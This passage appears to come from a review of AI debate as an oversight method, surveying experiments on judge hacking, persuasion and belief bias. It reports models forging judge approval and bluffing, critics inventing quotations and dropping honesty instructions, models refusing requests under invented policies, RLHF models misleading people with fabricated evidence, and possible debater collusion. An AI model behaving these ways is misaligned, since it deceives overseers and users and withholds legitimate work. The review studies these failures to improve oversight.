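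(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The difference of two percentage points is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic really raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Each peak is also the highest point on a noisy curve. A run that stays near its best level for longer has more chances to produce a high reading by luck than one that rises and then falls, so comparing peaks may have favoured debate.

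The larger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether solutions were correct. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and remained there.

This matters more than the peak because debate is meant for questions without an answer key. Developers who trained a model on a judge's approval alone would see only the rising reward, so they could stop at the 72.63% peak only by luck. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only about half of each training batch improved the proposer's solutions. But stopping late did little harm.

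Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the stable results hid a cycle of new tricks replacing old ones. They matched each version of the proposer and critic against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both players improved at first, but neither clearly improved after about 40% of the run. The researchers found no clear cycles like the one Irving and colleagues feared in 2018, in which debaters forget how to answer lies and lying returns.

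### What the model learned to do

The proposer trained without an opponent learned to add comments to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or a critic and assured the reader that the reasoning was sound. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

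In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, one at a time, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer counted each of the first seven letters as either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always remains and is typed first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

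The proposer's instructions mentioned an opponent called Bob, but this version had no opponent. In its solution, the proposer wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", described the judge following the argument, and predicted an "Easy win". The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and approved the answer. Over the run, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

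Such tricks also spread easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between reward on training problems and reward on held-out problems when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, persuasion generalises more easily than correct reasoning, which supports one part of the critics' case against debate.

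When a critic was present, the proposer did not hack in the same way, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the mathematics step by step. In one debate, the proposer looked for the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could reach its lower limit. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that at that limit, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked this, agreed, and rejected the answer.

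The critic also learned to object to correct work. It often pointed to ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers could be complex. These objections won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. In another published debate, the critic objected to how a correct solution handled a sequence that might begin with zero. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

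Most critics were told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. They often confirmed them early in training, but rarely by the end. A critic told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward had overridden the instruction to be honest, as skeptics of debate would expect. The critics' behavior did not make the proposer worse, because the judge could still reject most of the unfounded complaints.

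### When the judge is weaker

The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems alone. A proposer trained without an opponent fooled this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped further, making the proposer nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a critic it couldn't answer.

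The result differs from that of Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals added nothing in experiments with finished models. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal when they used the ordinary judge, whose performance was already stable. Rebuttals seem to help when the judge cannot find the answer unaided, which is the situation debate is meant for.

The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely said that the proposer had misread the question, adding bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, but it was easily swayed.

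The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides. In one example, the critic asked the judge to check a calculation carefully but didn't say what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and restated why it was correct, and the judge approved the solution. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a "tentative positive update" on extra turns, but say they had not hoped for this kind of behaviour from either player.

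This result does not fit neatly under either persuasion or truth. Training taught the critic to bluff and the proposer to bluster, but the proposer's reply undid enough of the critic's damage that the proposer kept learning mathematics.

### Players told to mislead

The researchers also instructed the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it usually did so, sometimes clumsily. In one case it tried five ways to solve a problem, found that none worked, and then gave an answer that did not follow from any of them. It occasionally told the judge about this instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

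With training, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. This happened with and without a critic, although training with a critic again reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable. Correct answers were apparently easier to defend than deliberate mistakes, even when the judge could be fooled.

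A critic told to cause wrong verdicts did not improve in the same way. Against the weakened judge, it kept reporting nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of these claims. The judge's verdicts became less reliable than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's accuracy still rose to about the same peak. The earlier, smaller run with unrestrained critics had also produced better solutions but worse verdicts.

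Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction at the top of a prompt, especially when obeying it loses reward. The experiment does not cover the possibility that a model with a harmful goal learned earlier might behave correctly during training to keep that goal. Debate also relies on both players trying to win. In their blog post, the researchers say that two already misaligned models could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that do not cooperate in this way and using the opposing rewards to prevent them from learning to.

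### A critic paid to convince the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main runs. To find out whether a critic could do better, the researchers used true answers to train two critics on solutions from a fixed model. They rewarded one for correctly labelling a solution as right or wrong, and the other when the judge reached the correct verdict, so the second critic had to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

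The first critic learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, while the second improved only slowly. The model could therefore recognise the truth on these problems but had difficulty convincing the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial assessment too rarely.

Critics without a word limit soon learned to win almost every debate by attacking everything. A critic trained with an answer key and rewarded for true verdicts improved slowly. The comparison is loose, since the two critics faced different proposers and had different tasks. But persuading this judge that a solution was wrong seems to have been easier to learn than persuading it of whatever was true. That casts some doubt on the 2018 proposal's central claim, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

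### The 150-word limit

In preliminary experiments without a length limit, critiques grew steadily longer. The judge favoured longer arguments, so the critic won on nearly every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed during training. Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Google DeepMind tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward of any critic that exceeded them. The limits did not apply to the proposer's original solution or to either player's private reasoning. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The successful result therefore came from a fairly narrow range of word limits.

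The researchers think the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. This advantage is useful up to a point, since it forces the proposer to make a very convincing case. Beyond that point, the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, and the reward no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

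Earlier theoretical research also restricted the debaters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes that research as the design of "rules of the game that constrain the AI debaters". The theorists prove that honest play wins under the rules they choose. The DeepMind team found its word limit by trial, and there is no proof that it will still work with a stronger critic or a different judge.

The word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so the limit doesn't seem to have mattered much on these problems. One wrong step often ruins a competition answer, and a critic can identify that step in a sentence or two. A flaw in a legal argument or a long piece of software might take pages to demonstrate.

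Limiting only the critic's length could also reward proposers for writing long, complicated solutions, because the critic has just 150 words to explain a mistake that the proposer has spread over 30 plausible steps. This would make the problem of obfuscated arguments worse. The competition problems were probably too short for this effect to appear.

The DeepMind researchers knew that their limit worked because they could check the proposer's accuracy against an answer key. Developers would need to choose a suitable limit without one. They could detect the worst failures, because a critic that wins almost every debate is suspicious when many of the solutions are probably correct. A critic that unfairly won a tenth of its debates would be much harder to notice.

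Kenton and colleagues hope to replace the limit with better rules, clearer instructions for the judge, or a stronger judge. Instructions alone may not be enough, because the weakened judge accepted the critic's bluffs even though its prompt included instructions to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

### Would the result hold outside maths?

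The researchers consider this the most important open question. They want to use debate for tasks such as research, summarising long documents and writing maintainable code, where no program can fully check the result. A maths problem has a definite answer, and the ordinary judge could find it about two thirds of the time. On a question of taste or values, a judge can't test an emphatic but mistaken critic's claims by calculating the answer itself.

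The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Even if the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. Judging might be easier in tasks where one serious error is enough to reject the work, because the judge would need only to confirm that error.

To measure debate's success on such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more capable AI model, kept out of training, in place of the true answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the ratings of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train other models on general requests, without an opponent.

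When the small judges gave ratings without reasoning first, the models they trained kept scoring higher with them but eventually scored lower with the large judge. When the small judges reasoned first, the models scored very well with both the small judges and the large one. But the researchers read the outputs and found that a model would refuse the user's request, invent a policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. In a creative-writing test with GPT-4.1 as judge, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time by using this strategy.

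So a stronger model's approval would not prove that debate had worked on a subjective task, and people would still need to read some of the outputs. A critic might have exposed the invented policies, because the fault is easy to describe, but Liu and colleagues did not include one.

### Can a judge resist without an opponent?

A separate study suggests that the decline without a critic was not limited to DeepMind's models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the model's approval of its own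 answers did not become inflated.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The purpose was to test how far a judge's approval can move away from the truth, which depends on how many wrong answers there are to approve:

gap = (1 − a) × w − a × r

Here a is the share of answers that are correct, w is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and r is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a. If a model is right 20% of the time, the gap can be up to 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured one of about 74. If a model is right 73% of the time, roughly DeepMind's peak without a critic, the gap can be at most 27 points. The gap can therefore be largest on tasks that the model in training usually gets wrong.

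Zhou also showed the same answers to judges from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, and to a larger Qwen model, without any further training. All of them accepted more wrong answers than before. A panel that approved an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Training against the whole panel produced answers that fooled a fourth judge more often.

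When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, only three of five runs showed clear inflation. In the DeepMind experiments, however, every model trained only on a judge's approval learned to exploit the judge.

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no opponent. Telling the judge to solve the problem independently before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could already solve most of these problems, but seeing a proposed answer led it to agree.

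Having the judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, this made a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly easier to fool, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Larger judges improved. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out most essays and advice.

Zhou describes debate as a distinct and complementary method, and neither study compared it with having the judge commit to an answer first. The comparison would be worthwhile on DeepMind's problems, where the ordinary judge could find about two thirds of the answers itself. Committing first might have prevented much of the hacking with less compute than training a critic. It would also have led the judge to reject correct solutions to the third of problems it could not solve, which are the ones where a supervisor needs a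 debate.

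## Confident falsehoods that misled human and AI judges

A model that Google DeepMind trained without a critic learned to win approval for wrong answers by sounding sure of them. Other researchers have measured how well confident falsehoods work on AI judges and on people. Their results support the critics' view that judges are easy to mislead, but few of the experiments gave the false side an opponent that could reply, so they provide much less evidence about debate.

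### A plain truth against a forceful lie

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had AI judges choose between true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model was given the correct answer and explained it, while a second was given a wrong answer and defended it. A third copy read both answers in random order, picked one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Phi and Qwen families, and limited the answers to between 30 and 300 words.

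Each side wrote a single answer without seeing the other's, so neither could rebut the other. The truthful model was also told to be neutral and avoid persuasive techniques, while the other was told to be forceful and emotional and never admit doubt. One question asked which Spanish football club plays in white and black and helped found La Liga. The correct answer was Real Union, but the false side replied, "It is the legendary club, Real Madrid!!"

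The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also calculated a version that gives more weight to confident mistakes:

weighted rate = total confidence on questions the judge got wrong / total confidence on all questions

They measured a judge's confidence by dividing its confidence rating by 5, then multiplying the result by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer when it had to name A or B. A judge that rates its confidence at 4 and assigns its choice a probability of 0.92 has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

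Suppose this is the judge's only mistake in four questions, and its confidence in the three correct verdicts is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The plain override rate is 25%. The weighted rate is higher:

0.736 / (0.736 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.736 / 2.536 ≈ 29%

The weighted rate exceeds the plain one whenever a judge is more confident in its mistakes than in its verdicts overall.

Agarwal and Khanna plot the weighted rates in charts but do not give an overall figure for each model. For most models, the rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose for the Mistral model and stayed fairly low for Phi-4. The judges were usually less confident when they were wrong, but Phi-4 often gave its mistakes high confidence ratings. Most models were misled more on ordinary questions than on those the dataset labels adversarial.

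The experiment shows that a small AI judge can pick a forceful false answer over a bland true one. The researchers did not test whether the false answer would also beat an equally forceful true one. They also did not report how often the judges would have been wrong without reading either answer, and small models may already repeat many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. When both debaters had the same instructions and could reply, as in the hidden-text experiment of 2024, judges usually chose the correct answer.

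### AI models that do argue back

Researchers also use "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question and try to agree. No separate judge picks a winner, and no model earns a reward for winning. But the models answer each other, so researchers can use the method to test whether a wrong argument can sway a model that began with the right answer.

In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model graded answers and then discussed their verdicts. When they disagreed at first, incorrect arguments swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.8% for one copy working alone to 87.0% after discussion, because the copies stopped as soon as they agreed and most of their initial verdicts were right. A copy that faces two mistaken copies is under more pressure to change its verdict than a judge who hears one debater on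 each side.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which of them was right, so a judge would gain almost nothing by siding with the more confident one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports correlations between confidence and correctness of only 0.02 to 0.17 before discussion. Confidence was an even poorer guide after discussion than after each model reviewed its own answer alone. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence after discussion had a correlation of 0.10 with correctness and 0.69 with the models' own earlier confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 60% to 70% were right 63% of the time, and those with at least 90% were right about 58% of the time.

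*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined the probability a model assigns to each token as it writes, a kind of confidence that readers cannot see. One copy of GPT-4o mini, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and another, the Auditor, criticised its reasoning. A third model was to read the exchange and decide the score. Separately, GPT-5 mini rated how well each argument followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence, and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence.

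The average correlation between confidence and the ratings was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. The researchers also tested whether low confidence could identify serious failures by calculating the chance that it would correctly rank a failed argument against a sound one. That chance was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried many ways to summarise confidence and reported the strongest relationship.

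An opponent did reply in this experiment, but despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test whether a false case could win. The reported results cover only essay scoring and do not include the accuracy of the final scores. They matter for debate mainly because a critic's hidden confidence seems to be a poor indicator of bad criticism. That would make hidden confidence harder to use against critics like those in the training runs, which learned to attack correct solutions.

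### Human feedback that made errors more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval teaches models to fool people. They trained models with common RLHF methods, without telling them to deceive, and then asked people to check the models' work. The models are now old and were small even then, with 7 billion parameters.

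In one task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. It first learned to imitate arguments from the human debates of 2023. One version then received rewards from a model of the human judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected, and another from a model of the votes on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

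The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers could see the whole passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators approved more of the trained models' work in all three cases, although correctness barely improved.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
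|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators were not simply making less effort.

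On the reading task, the trained model invented better evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's more readable attempt.

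When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' mistakes fooled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training in general. DeepMind later found the same with AI judges.

This is good evidence that models can learn to persuade people without becoming more accurate, even if their developers never ask for persuasion. But the evaluators had no opponent to help them, so the experiment shows the problem that debate is supposed to solve. An opponent with more than three minutes to read could have pointed out that the statistics were not in the passage, and a critic of the code could have supplied a test that it failed.

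### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People may also be easy to mislead when a model is told to deceive them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI model that argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false, so the side arguing against was nearly always closer to the truth.

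The table shows the average change in belief. In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the model to lie.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
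| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the side arguing for the truth did not consistently move participants further. When GPT-4o could lie, the two sides were about equally effective, and among the newer models, the more effective side varied. Arguing against a theory did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favor.

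Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced the false side's effect by about 60% compared with the standard version and barely changed the other side's. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Part of the reduction in effect came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, about 15% of the total. In these, it often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

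A truth-only rule therefore helps, but a model can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. The dishonest consultant in the 2023 experiment did this with genuine quotations about a Russian spy. The rule may also be hard to maintain in debate training, since most of DeepMind's critics stopped following their instruction to be honest. The developer of GPT-5.2, a newer model, seems to have given it a similar restraint. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and participants' belief fell by 14 points on average.

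Nobody argued back during the conversations, but Costello and colleagues had an AI correct the false claims in a second conversation afterwards. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction.

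The correction is the closest thing to an opponent in these experiments, and its success is encouraging for debate. But it was an easier test than a debate would be. The researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them and gave it no chance to defend its claims. In a debate, the two sides would accuse each other, and the judge wouldn't know which to trust.

### How the number of claims affects persuasion

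*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to one persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

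The AI models still changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. It had been writing about 294 words per message and replying almost instantly. With messages of about 55 words and an average wait of 92 seconds, it tied with the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

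Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Averages for only 13 groups can make a relationship look stronger than it is among individual conversations, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself. Even so, the explanation fits the effect of the limits well.

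Policy proposals have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the better side won. It does show that people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

Only the person being persuaded argued against the persuader. Two copies of a model debating each other can produce claims at the same speed, so neither has the advantage that the AI had over the human experts. But a false claim may take one sentence to make and several to refute, and a debater who makes 37 claims may leave the opponent without room to answer them all. This is a reason for word limits, which Khan and colleagues and DeepMind imposed.

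### When does the truth help a lone adviser?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test using questions with known answers. People answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In three of the four experiments, the adviser was always an AI model. People again had only one adviser at a time.

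In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the AI always disagreed with them. It changed their answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, where the participants had begun with high confidence, the truth did better:

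| Adviser | Success when right | Success when wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

The advantage was statistically significant for human advisers and narrowly missed the usual threshold for GPT-5. The difference between the two was too uncertain to show that people are worse liars than AI models. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser's truth advantage is about one percentage point when the person is 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points when they are 90% confident.

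This is a serious problem for supervision, because people most need help with questions they are unsure about. If a lone adviser can argue almost as persuasively for a false answer as for a true one on such questions, debate must give the true answer an advantage, through the opponent or through evidence the judge can check.

The study offers some hope that conversation favors true answers, perhaps because it lets people test the reasoning. When participants received no feedback and the AI disagreed with an answer they had felt confident about, talking with it changed their answer in 81% of cases when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. When the AI only stated its answer, without explanation or conversation, the figures were 25% and 32%. The comparison is exploratory, and each adviser was either always right or always wrong in these conversations, so some of the difference may reflect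 trust that people had built up earlier.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An AI that had argued only for wrong answers in four conversations persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, while an AI that had been right all four times persuaded 95%. In the second experiment, participants did not find out whether their answers were correct, and the figures were 89% and 90%.

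Bowman had expected careful judges to learn to resist a fallacy that repeatedly fooled them. These results suggest that judges learn this only if someone shows them they were fooled. Developers could train judges on questions with known answers, but the judges might not recognise the same trick in a subject where the answers aren't known.

### What an opponent would have to overcome

The experiments with lone persuaders support the critics' premise that confident falsehoods can mislead both people and AI models, and that training on approval can make this worse. They do not show that debate would mislead judges too, because an opponent could change the result. In the 2023 experiment, dishonest human experts fooled the judge much less often when they faced an opponent.

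An opponent can supply a fact that the dishonest side left out, but it is less clear that an opponent helps against invented facts. If the judge cannot tell true claims from false ones, a truthful denial may look like one more unsupported claim, and the dishonest side can deny it in turn. The truthful side would then need evidence the judge can check, such as verified quotations.

To separate the effect of an opponent from that of a persuasive style, researchers would need to show the same judges one AI in some cases and two equally skilled AIs in others, with the same word limits and freedom to persuade. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. On claims about Covid and climate change, AI judges became much less accurate when a lone consultant argued for the wrong verdict, but their accuracy was more stable with two debaters.

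## Judges who start with a wrong belief

In most debate experiments, the judge knew little about the question beforehand. But many people already have opinions about the questions an AI might debate. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that belief bias could keep judges from rejecting a false claim they find familiar. A debater might then win by telling judges what they already think. Two studies recorded judges' beliefs before the debate. Human judges became more accurate in both, but results with AI judges depended on the model.

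### Contested claims about Covid

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about Covid, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

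Each judge gave a verdict, questioned either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. The models could cite articles, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
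| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Before the debates, the sceptics were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general beliefs about Covid evidently had little effect on their verdicts on these claims. A judge's first verdict on a claim is therefore a better guide than those general beliefs to what the judge already thought about it.

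The consultancy sessions show how much a lone adviser gains by agreeing with the judge. This table gives the share of sessions in which the judge finally chose the consultant's answer:

| Consultant's answer | Judge agreed at the start | Judge disagreed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Wrong | 81.1% | 50.7% |

The consultant's truth advantage was 24 points when it contradicted the judge but less than 9 points when it agreed, because judges seldom gave up a wrong belief that the consultant had endorsed.

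In a debate, one side always argues against the judge's initial belief. This did more to keep correct judges from switching than to correct mistaken ones. Among judges who began at least 70% confident in the right answer, 13.1% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Among those who began at least 70% confident in the wrong answer, only a third corrected themselves after a debate, compared with 41.9% after consultancy, though that difference could easily be chance.

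Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.272 to 0.231. In consultancy it rose from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

The comparison with consultancy is weakened by how the researchers selected the debate judges. They chose 51 of the consultancy judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised, which may explain some of debate's lead but would not explain why their accuracy rose between the first verdict and the second.

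### Which arguments did the models use?

Two AI models searched the transcripts for known persuasion strategies. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models detected for 67% of claims in debates and for 43% to 56% in consultancy. Consultants defending wrong answers presented conflicting evidence less often than those defending right ones, and appealed more often to critical thinking. Debaters pointed out fallacies or inconsistencies for only 7% or 8% of claims. Attempts to build rapport, arouse empathy or tell stories were rare in both formats.

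This is mildly encouraging, since critics of debate would expect more emotional appeals. But nobody had trained these models to win, so the results show how GPT-4o argues by default.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, each given a persona based on a real participant's age, politics, Covid beliefs and other details. These judges were right 77.3% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. When the debaters could also read the persona and adapt to it, accuracy was 78.5%. Knowing the judge's beliefs did not help the dishonest side overall, but both sides had the same information, so their efforts may have cancelled out.

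The personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with their verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one, so its higher accuracy is weak evidence about how tailored arguments would affect real people.

### Counting corrections and reversals separately

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used questions on which a wrong general belief would lead to wrong answers. The questions consisted of 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In a pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever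 built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false statement.

The researchers first asked each person about the general topic. They balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges started with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one. Each judge then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Because the researchers had both answers from each judge, they could separate two movements that a single accuracy figure combines:

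change in accuracy = share moving from wrong to right − share moving from right to wrong

These are the results for human judges:

| Format | Judges | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 16 | 18 | 39 |

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate (p = 0.028) and fell slightly in consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. About one in ten judges who began with the right answer gave it up after a debate, compared with 44% after hearing a lone consultant. Judges' average confidence nevertheless rose more in consultancy (from 57% to 73%) than in debate (from 58% to 68%).

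Judges with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, but this was still below the 50% expected from guessing. The group was small, and its improvement was not statistically significant on its own. The debate judges as a whole also began below 50%, so anything that made them doubt their opinions would have raised their accuracy somewhat. But that would not explain why so few of the judges who began with the correct answer changed their minds.

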